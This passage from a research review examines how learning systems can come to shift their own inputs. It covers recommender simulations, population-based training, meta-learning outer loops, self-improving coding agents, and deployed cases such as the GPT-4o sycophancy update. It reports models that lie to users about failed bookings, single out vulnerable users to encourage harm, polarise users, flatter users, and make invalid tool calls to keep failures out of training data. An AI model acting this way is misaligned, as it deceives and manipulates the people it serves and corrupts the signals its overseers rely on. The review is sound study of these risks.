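An alternative explanation is that PBT produces better recommenders, which cause more shift whatever their incentives. The update rules make this plausible. A reader type with a single strong interest gains 0.03 loyalty each time it sees its favourite kind of article, while a type with ten equal interests gains less than 0.01 from any article. A recommender that only tries to show each reader what they like best therefore increases the share of readers who are easier to predict. It also strengthens the interests it has correctly identified.

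To deal with this, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT had caused less shift of both kinds than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only fairly strong predictors can act on the incentive that PBT reveals.

This comparison counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, but it does not hold time constant. Recommenders trained with PBT reach a given accuracy sooner, when their readers have had less time to change, which could explain why they caused less shift below 60%. Reaching accuracy sooner could also explain the result above 60%, because the comparison averages over all time steps, and a recommender that passes 60% early spends longer above it while shift accumulates. Accuracy is also partly a result of shift, since a recommender scores better once its readers have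 become easier to predict. Two recommenders with the same score may therefore differ in how well they would have predicted the original readers.

A cleaner test would stop training the recommenders, run each one in a fresh copy of the original site, and compare the shifts caused by recommenders that predicted the original readers equally well. Any difference would then come from what they recommended rather than how long they had been running.

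The accuracy figures also conflict with the published equations. Because a reader type's squared interests add up to 1, no reader can click any one type of article with a probability above about 24%, so no recommender could average 60% accuracy. The experiments probably scaled the interests up before converting them into probabilities, or measured accuracy in some other way. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to find out which, since this affects how much a recommender can gain from changing its readers.

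### What the simulation assumes

Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality and stress that they built the shift into it. The experiment can therefore show only whether PBT increases the shift, not how much shift a real site would have. Their results were similar across settings as long as the reader types started out about equally common and α₁ was larger than α₂. They suspect that if interests change too quickly, recommenders have to keep relearning the task, which leaves little for the outer loop to exploit. An established news site may not meet either condition, since some groups of readers usually outnumber others from the start.

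A simulation gives some support to the assumption that exposure increases interest. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. They gradually rated these genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. But this may reflect the text about people that language models are trained on as much as how people behave.

Real readers may also resist this influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who click less and less to protect their original opinions. This can prevent long-run drift in their opinions, but they eventually stop clicking altogether. In the simulated news site, readers can become less loyal, but their interest in whatever they see always rises.

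### Simulations with an explicit long horizon

Other researchers have studied recommenders whose objective directly includes future clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same simulated users. The users' preferences can move around a circle. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are in certain regions, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

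The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences strongly towards one region. The myopic recommender did the same much more weakly, even though its objective didn't reward it for doing so. Neither recommender had an outer loop, so this is good evidence that a longer horizon can increase preference shift by itself, and that some shift happens without a long horizon.

Carroll and colleagues also scored the items users chose by two other standards, the users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random. They then trained two more recommenders to do well on all three measures.

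| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, all three measures | Long-horizon, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender gave users almost nothing of value, judged by their original preferences. The recommender that did best by those preferences also had a long horizon, but its objective penalised shifts in preferences. A long horizon therefore helped the recommender pursue whatever its objective rewarded, including leaving preferences alone. This ranking held when Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommenders on a model of users learned from past interactions. They caution that they designed the environment to reward manipulation,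 and that other environments may not do so.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a Q-learner made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own. The learner spent roughly the first quarter of each session working out the user's politics, the second quarter mostly showing opposing articles, and the rest showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did not follow this pattern with centrists, whom it could not polarise.

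This strategy needs a long horizon because it loses clicks before it gains them. One left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so recommending a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. The simulation caps click probabilities at 75%. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the cap, they would lose 2.1 clicks, and fifteen left-wing articles afterwards would gain 5.25.

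Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a simple strategy of recommending sources at random for the first ten articles, then sticking with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. They take this as evidence that a recommender could do well without deliberate polarisation. But about a third of the random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, so some of this strategy's reward may also have come from polarising users. They also criticised Krueger and colleagues for using PBT with simple networks rather than the deep reinforcement learning common in recent recommender research. Their own experiment used a simpler form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy.

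A long horizon and selection can also favour the same policy. In an example from *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), a site has two equally common types of user, and each user's type is unknown. Users stay after a recommendation they like and leave after one they dislike. The first type likes category A 95% of the time and category B 79% of the time. The second type likes A 10% of the time and B 81% of the time.

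Category B is the better myopic choice, since 80% of users like it at first, compared with 52.5% for A. But always recommending A gives an average of about 9.6 liked recommendations per user, compared with 4.0 for B, because users of the first type stay much longer. Always recommending A also drives away nearly all users of the second type immediately.

An outer loop could find this policy without adding up any future rewards. Suppose it compared two sites with separate groups of users, one always recommending A and the other always recommending B. In the second round, 87% of the remaining users on the first site would like their recommendation, against 80% on the second, so a comparison based on that round alone would favour A. By then A would also be the better myopic choice for the first site's remaining users. The inner loop would therefore stop working against the outer loop's selection,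 unlike in the unit tests, and a longer interval between comparisons might offer little protection.

### Simulated users of language models

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reinforcement-learning recommenders and several methods for training language models on human feedback have objectives that can reward influencing what people want. More recent simulations study such training directly, but most test something other than auto-induced shift.

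Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations had only one or two turns. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else.

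The harmful reply itself earned the better rating, so the model needed neither a long horizon nor competition between learners. Williams and colleagues also generated the opening situations in advance, so the model could not gain by changing who came to it later. Myopic training would therefore not have prevented the manipulation.

Selection can have a similar effect when the audience never changes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had language models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose the better of each pair, and the models then trained on the chosen messages. Harmful content, such as disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. In one case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The audiences selected between messages rather than learners,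 and could choose a message only for its immediate appeal. More harmful output after selection is therefore not enough to show that a system has learned to shape its future inputs.

A longer horizon can even reduce manipulation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, partly because the assistant falsely claimed that products met their requirements. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and real value rose. The assistant could not influence how the simulator predicted the outcome of a given purchase, so misleading the customer no longer raised ratings in the same way.

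Feedback loops can also change people or models without either mechanism. In the simulations of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), people and language models learned from each other, and their beliefs became less diverse. In the paper's theoretical model, such outcomes result from the feedback loop and from too much trust in what the other side says. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that keeps updating on feedback from encouraging simulated users who accept refusals. If harmless feedback can gradually misalign a model, worsening behaviour over many updates is weak evidence of a hidden incentive.

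Simulated users are also an imperfect substitute for people. El and Zou checked one of their results with human participants, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. But *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people directly and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and less varied, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. The lack of variety matters especially for shifts in the user base, which benefit the learner only if users differ.

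## Evidence from meta-learning research: how far ahead outer loops look

Most of the recommender and chatbot simulations had no outer loop. Meta-learning researchers have studied outer loops in detail, usually to speed up training or improve its results. Their experiments show that an outer loop can lengthen or shorten a learner's horizon. Some outer loops produce learners that accept losses now for gains many episodes later, while others, including PBT with commonly used settings, discard learners whose gains would come too late.

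### Outer loops that score several episodes

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward within one episode. In multi-episode meta-reinforcement learning, the outer loop sums the reward over a series of episodes in the same task, and the agent keeps its memory between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes one such method, RL², as training a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) to learn its next task efficiently.

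An invented example shows why this scoring favours early sacrifice. In each episode, an agent can take a familiar path worth 1 or an unfamiliar one, which is worth 3 in 30% of tasks and 0 in the rest. The unfamiliar path earns 0.9 on average, so an outer loop that scores a single episode favours the familiar one. Over ten episodes of the same task, an agent that tries the unfamiliar path once and then keeps to the better one earns 15.3 on average, compared with 10 for an agent that never tries it. The agent gives up some expected reward in the first episode to learn which path will earn more later, but it does not change the environment.

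Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a similar sacrifice over whole training runs. Their outer loop adjusted an update rule, a neural network that converts an agent's experience into changes to its policy. The rule received the length of the run and the fraction completed, and the outer loop scored it on the agent's performance at the end. At any step, agents in long runs typically did worse than agents in shorter runs, but they finished with higher rewards. Their policies stayed random for longer, which gave them more time to explore.

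### Shaping another learner

Opponent shaping goes further, because the agent changes what it will face later. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent, M-FOS, to influence how another agent learns. The two play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3.

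After each episode, the opponent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward, treating M-FOS as a fixed part of the environment. M-FOS chooses a new policy for every episode, and its outer loop adds up the rewards from 100 episodes. By comparison, the REINFORCE outer loop in the unit tests added up the rewards from at most 100 single moves.

| Pairing | First player's average reward | Second player's average reward |
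|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA, an earlier method, accounts for the opponent's next update but not later ones. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, until the opponent learns to cooperate. It then alternates between defecting and a policy that rewards cooperation just enough to keep the opponent cooperating. The opponent updates in steps too small to keep up with these changes, and scores less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

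Selection can also produce this behaviour. Lu and colleagues replaced the gradient-based outer loop with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and randomly alters copies of them. With this change, M-FOS averaged −0.745 and the ordinary learner averaged −1.69.

In a second game, two agents collect coins on a small grid. When one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other's reward falls by 2. Over 16 episodes, Lu and colleagues found that the opponent increasingly picked up coins of its own colour, which spared M-FOS the penalty. Since the opponent's behaviour is part of M-FOS's environment, this directly measures a learner's effect on its own future inputs. But the objective explicitly rewarded long-term results, so the experiment shows how far ahead an outer loop can look without settling whether one would overcome a myopic inner loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the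 method could one day shape recommendation systems and trading models.

### Evolved motives and the level of selection

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined PBT with learners whose horizon was shorter than the outer loop's. In its Cleanup game, five agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean a distant water supply, which earns no reward. The inner loop used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. PBT ranked the agents by their reward over whole 1,000-step episodes.

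Even with this longer scoring period, the agents' total reward in Cleanup settled at 0 when PBT was used alone. Wang and colleagues then gave the agents reward networks, which added a bonus based on how well all five players had recently done, and used PBT to evolve the networks' parameters.

| Who played together | Reward networks | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | 0 |
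| Random agents | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | No better |
| Similarly cooperative agents | None | No better |
| Similarly cooperative agents | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | Very high |
| Random agents | One shared by all five, selected on the group's reward | About as high |

When agents play in random groups, one that cleans bears the whole burden but shares the extra apples with four others, so selection on individual reward does not favour a network that encourages cleaning. Grouping cooperative agents together directs more of the benefits of cooperation to other cooperators. Sharing a network has a similar effect, because every apple the group gains counts towards the score of the network that encouraged the cleaning.

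The third row is more surprising because PBT copies policies as well as reward networks, so it could have spread cooperative policies directly, as it did in the unit tests. A likely reason it didn't is that agents trained for 4 million steps before becoming eligible for replacement, which gave the inner loop plenty of time to undo any cooperation.

A reward network avoids this problem because it changes the inner loop's objective. In the prisoner's dilemma unit test, an evolved bonus of more than 1/2 for cooperating would make even a learner with a discount factor of zero cooperate, and longer intervals would then strengthen the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not test a discount factor of zero, but their result suggests a risk for designers who let an outer loop adjust the reward. Even a reward that counts only the current step can encourage actions that the outer loop favoured for their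 later effects.

### Short-horizon bias

Many outer loops use short-term results because long-term ones take too long to collect. To tune a learning rate, for example, an outer loop may repeat part of the training thousands of times, so engineers often score the learning rate after a hundred steps of a run that will last many thousands. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this leads to learning rates that are far too low.

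The problem arises only when updates are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose one direction is 100 times as steep as another, and the learning rate is scaled so that a rate of 1 would remove all the error in the steep direction in one noiseless step. At a rate of 0.5, training removes 0.5% of the remaining error in the gentle direction per step, or about 71% over 250 steps. At a rate of 0.05, it removes only 12% over the same period. But the lower rate reduces the random variance in the steep direction by a factor of 13, and most of that reduction happens within about 30 steps. An outer loop that scores the learner after 30 steps therefore measures a large benefit from the lower rate and almost none of the lost progress in the gentle direction.

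Wu and colleagues compared learning schedules on a simulated problem with 1,000 such directions. A schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while one chosen for its result at step 250 reached 4.25. Without noise, the two schedules matched. For a network that classified handwritten digits, tuning the schedule over 100 steps instead of the full 20,000 made the training loss at step 20,000 more than 1,000 times as high.

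Lengthening the scoring period also creates difficulties for gradient-based outer loops. These loops compute how a small change to a setting affects every later update, and that effect can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Engineers therefore often cut the calculation into short windows. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) started one outer loop with the learning rate near its best value. Using short windows moved it away from that value, because the gradients on the whole pointed in the wrong direction.

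Jackson and colleagues found the same limitation in learned update rules. They trained one version of their rule with gradients from short windows and another with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the rule and move towards those that give better results. Evolution strategies don't need to trace effects back through each update, so they could score whole training runs. Both versions received the same information about the run's length. The evolved rule adapted to it, but the gradient-trained rule followed almost the same schedule whatever the length, and its agents earned less reward at every length tested.

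These experiments concern how far ahead an outer loop looks along a training run. The digit classifier could not affect which digits it saw next, so its outer loop could not reward auto-induced shift.

### Greedy collapse in population-based training

PBT can be short-sighted in a similar way. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated bodies. PBT compared the agents every million steps and replaced the worst quarter. For comparison, a random search trained 32 agents with different hyperparameters and replaced none of them.

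| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Multiple-frequency PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
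| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

After a billion steps, PBT had fallen behind random search on every task except Hopper. On Walker2D it had barely improved since step 50 million.

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Lowering the learning rate often improves performance immediately, so PBT copies agents with low rates, which then improve too slowly to find better strategies. Repeated copying also makes the agents more alike. PBT sometimes fell behind independent agents even when every agent kept the same fixed hyperparameters, so this second problem can occur without any tuning. In the humanoid task, populations could get stuck on strategies such as running on one leg, because any move away from them lowers the reward at first.

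Their remedy divides the population into four groups of eight agents, which make replacements every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. If an agent in a slow group outperforms one in a faster group, both its network parameters and its hyperparameters can replace those of the faster group's agent. If the faster group's agent does better, the slow group copies only the network parameters and keeps its own hyperparameters, so it doesn't inherit learning rates that fell too early. This version had the highest final reward on all five tasks.

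Greedy collapse is consistent with the unit tests, where the benefit of cooperating arrived one step later, in time for the next comparison or the one after it. In the humanoid task, the benefit of a high learning rate may take tens of millions of steps to appear, and PBT makes many comparisons in the meantime. PBT may therefore favour learners that gain quickly from changing their inputs and eliminate those that would gain slowly. Adding slower groups could give the slow-gaining learners time to benefit, but Doulazmi and colleagues' tasks don't test this.

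### How slow starters survive selection

An outer loop that scores only current performance can still favour long-term improvement if it lets enough weaker candidates survive. In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans (2021) gave each simulated organism a fitness value and a second number that set how widely its offspring's fitness varied but did not affect its own fitness.

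In one version, only the fittest organism survived each generation and produced all 1,000 offspring. The second number showed no clear trend. In the other version, less fit lineages shrank gradually and disappeared only when their share of the population fell below 1 in 1,000. In this version the second number rose steadily, because lineages with more varied offspring were more likely to produce very fit descendants. The single-survivor version did better at first, but the other version overtook it.

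*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay written in the MATS research programme, argues that noise in selection can have a similar effect. In a population of N, chance swamps fitness differences smaller than about 1/N. Suppose a trait costs an individual s but eventually gives its lineage an advantage d. Noise hides the cost if N is below 1/s, while selection can detect the advantage if N is above 1/d. The trait can therefore spread if

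1/d ≤ N ≤ 1/s

With a loss of 0.1% and an advantage of 1%, for example, the population would have to be between 100 and 1,000. The derivation, which the essay calls very heuristic, treats the loss and the advantage as single numbers, although the outcome also depends on how long the advantage takes to appear. The unit tests showed no such upper limit in populations of up to 1,000, but cooperation in those tests soon improved the learner's score and did not need noise to persist.

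### Outer loops over language-model agents

Some recent outer loops select among language-model agents that rewrite their own software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. Each new agent is a modified copy of a parent from the archive and is scored on a coding benchmark. The agents can edit their own code but not the process that selects parents. The archive preserves several lineages, like the larger population in Frans's experiment. SICA, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), selects more greedily by having the agent with the best benchmark results make the next improvement.

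*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between agents' coding performance and their potential for further improvement, so it estimates an agent's potential from the combined benchmark results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 48%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 58%. Selection based on descendants would favour B despite its lower score. To choose which agent to modify next, the system draws a plausible success rate at random for each family, so families with few results can still be chosen.

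This is the most explicit extension of an outer loop's horizon among these coding systems, and it gives an agent a way to influence later inputs. An agent's descendants must modify the code it writes, so the metric can reward an edit that lowers the agent's own score but makes later improvements easier. The metric doesn't show whether the agent made the edit for that reason. The benchmark tasks stay the same whatever the agents do, so the agents can't cause the kind of shift that a recommender can.

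Work on such systems has continued with *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes an agent that changes its own tools while working on a task. The agent's earlier actions therefore change its later working conditions within a single run, before any outer loop compares it with other agents.

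Language models can also write learning algorithms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model propose new algorithms after seeing how earlier ones had performed. They note that such searches typically evaluate tens of candidates, whereas one earlier evolutionary search evaluated 30,000. With so few candidates, selection has little chance to build a far-sighted strategy from small changes. But a language model could propose one outright, so a small number of selection steps may protect less against far-sighted strategies than it would with random mutations.

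Apart from the work on opponent shaping, none of these studies appears to have directly measured how a learner affects its own future inputs. None seems to have repeated the unit tests' comparison of myopic learners with and without an outer loop either.

### What determines the effective horizon

A simple case shows how the main variables interact. Suppose a learner following some strategy loses 1 unit of reward per step for 30 steps and then gains half a unit per step.

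**Scoring window.** If the outer loop adds up all rewards from the start, the strategy scores higher only after 90 steps. If it scores only the latest step, as PBT did in the unit tests, the strategy scores higher from step 31 onwards. When a strategy gives up reward early to gain more later, a shorter scoring window can therefore favour it sooner, because the window leaves out the early loss.

A learner compared every 10 steps must survive three comparisons before it benefits from the strategy, whereas one compared every 50 steps benefits before the first. The inner loop may undo the behaviour in the meantime, so the interval that most favours the strategy is long enough for the benefit to appear but short enough for the behaviour to survive.

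**Number of selection steps.** If the strategy's share grows by 2% relative to its rivals' share at each comparison, that relative share doubles in 35 comparisons. In Doulazmi and colleagues' billion-step runs, the slowest group had about 20 comparisons, enough for relative growth of about 50%, and the fastest had about 1,000. A weak advantage could therefore spread through the fastest group but remain rare in the slowest.

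Noisy scores can help the learner survive until its later benefit appears. If the scores were so noisy that PBT replaced a random fifth of the population each time, the learner would have a 51% chance of surviving the three early comparisons. Without noise, its low score could eliminate it at the first. But the noise must be weak enough for the later benefit to affect the rankings. Noise in the inner loop's updates can have the opposite effect. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it made low learning rates look better in the short term.

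## Deployed systems: version testing and user feedback as outer loops

People can also act as the outer loop, which was a program in the earlier examples. A company might train several versions of a model, test each on some of its customers, and keep the version they return to most. Training is the inner loop, and the company's choice is the outer loop. Even if training scores each click or reply separately, the company's choice depends on how customers behave over days or weeks, after each version has had time to affect them.

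*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During reinforcement learning, the model received a fixed conversation history and was scored only on its next reply. Engineers then ran week-long A/B tests, typically giving the new model to a random 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%. They compared the two groups on engagement breadth (how often the average user was active during the week) and engagement depth (average total use among people who used the characters at all). They also chose a learning algorithm this way, switching to a different reinforcement-learning loss after it raised breadth by 1.52%.

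### How much a choice between versions can select

Selection of this kind may be too weak to find a far-sighted strategy, because people compare few candidates. A choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of five carries at most 2.3 bits. Meta released eight versions after the characters' public launch. If each release was a choice between the new model and the old one, the eight decisions carried at most 8 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 256.

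PBT can use far more information. With 20 learners, there are about 8.8 million ways to pick four to copy and four to replace, so each comparison can supply up to 23 bits, and 200 comparisons can supply up to 4,600. Noise lowers all these figures. For example, a test that identifies the better of two versions 75% of the time supplies only 0.19 bits.

With so few candidates, there may not be a suitable one. In the prisoner's dilemma unit test, the strongly cooperative learners that PBT spread were so rare that a random pair would include one less than 3% of the time.

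The count is less reassuring when the candidates aren't random. If ordinary training or an engineer's idea has already produced a version with the strategy, a single choice is enough to keep it. Picking the best of eight possible weights for user feedback also takes only three bits of information. Companies make more choices than their release history shows. For example, Nie and colleagues A/B tested promising changes to the training method as well as every model update.

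### Conditions for a real example

A deployed system would reproduce the effect seen in the unit tests only if all of the following were true:

1. The system changed its users or its other inputs.
2. The change raised the system's score.
3. A selection step rewarded the higher score.
4. The per-step objective alone would not have produced the behaviour.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because many ways of influencing people pay off immediately.

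### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this behaviour probably resulted from a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

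A selection step then favoured the result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers created many candidate updates and narrowed them to a handful with intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. If "a handful" means five, the A/B test supplied at most 2.3 bits of information, but it helped decide which model hundreds of millions of people would use.

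This is good evidence that an outer loop rewarded return visits, but the per-reply reward alone could have produced the flattery. A flattering reply can earn an immediate thumbs-up, and OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, a comparison ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day.

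OpenAI hasn't published the rival candidates' scores, so it's unclear how much the A/B test affected the released model's sycophancy. The test made little difference if every candidate was about equally sycophantic, but if HH was unusually sycophantic, the test may have determined whether the public received a sycophantic model.

There is some evidence that ChatGPT changed its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be partly because people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and some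 protested that its successor was colder. GPT-4o may have made these people more attached to its style, or it may have kept users who already liked that style. Either would affect ChatGPT's future inputs, but neither would show that GPT-4o scored better as a result.

OpenAI probably continued to select for return visits after the withdrawal. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

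### Training on reactions and ratings

Experiments with user feedback show how much a per-reply reward can do without an outer loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained three models, giving the predicted chance of a heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested all three on live users.

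| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Models trained for hearts learned to say goodbye more and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. Han and colleagues suspect that this increases short-term approval but reduces long-term engagement. If so, an outer loop that selected for retention would discourage the goodbyes and might favour flattery that keeps people talking.

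Love reactions also seem to depend little on how a model has affected its users. Han and colleagues took ten models they had not trained to earn Love reactions, scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the scores with changes in Love reactions during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Because the prompts were fixed, the scores couldn't reflect anything the models had done to their users. The replies themselves therefore probably explain most of the difference in Love reactions, unless the models with more lovable replies also changed their users more.

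Choices based on these live tests can also be noisy. Each model answered a million prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain still ran from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could miss this behaviour, since the model scored about the same on them as it had before training. An A/B test might even favour such a model, because if 2% of users became 50% more likely to give a thumbs-up and the rest didn't change, the average would rise by 1%.

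Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. When they optimised over up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what a longer horizon would add.

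### What Meta's successive versions show

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch of its characters increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, reduced depth by 2.9%. Yet the reward model, which was trained to predict which replies people prefer, had scored version 12's replies to user messages higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model.

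The characters' inputs clearly changed between versions. Training on conversations from the latest model's traffic, rather than from earlier versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of preferences correctly in that month's batch of existing conversations but only 57.2% in October's. Each new Meta model may have changed how people talked to the characters, but new users, new features and current events could also have contributed to the shift, and these figures don't separate the effects.

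Before releasing a version, Nie and colleagues also ran a test that limits any benefit from shaping the conversation. At every turn, a human evaluator compared replies from two models, and the conversation then continued with one of the two replies, chosen at random regardless of the evaluator's preference. Both models thus replied to the same history, and neither consistently controlled it. In the A/B tests, by contrast, each model talked with its own users for a week. A version that won the A/B test but lost the side-by-side comparison might have won by shaping its conversations, although novelty or differences between users and evaluators could also explain the result.

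### Models retrained within hours

Some companies now retrain models on data from live users several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests edits in the Cursor code editor and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0, so the model should suggest an edit only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data to train the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

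The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. The model changed which predictions users saw, but these figures aren't evidence that it changed the users.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to influence its own training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead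 of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Both behaviours had an immediate benefit, so neither needed an outer loop.

Updating a model every few hours doesn't by itself create strong selection. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through fixed test suites and releases it if the results show no significant regression. Fixed tests can't reward a model for changing its users. If each version simply replaces the last, the process resembles the repeated retraining studied in performative prediction more than it resembles PBT. Cursor has also used A/B tests, which could reward effects on users. In these tests, an improved Composer reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

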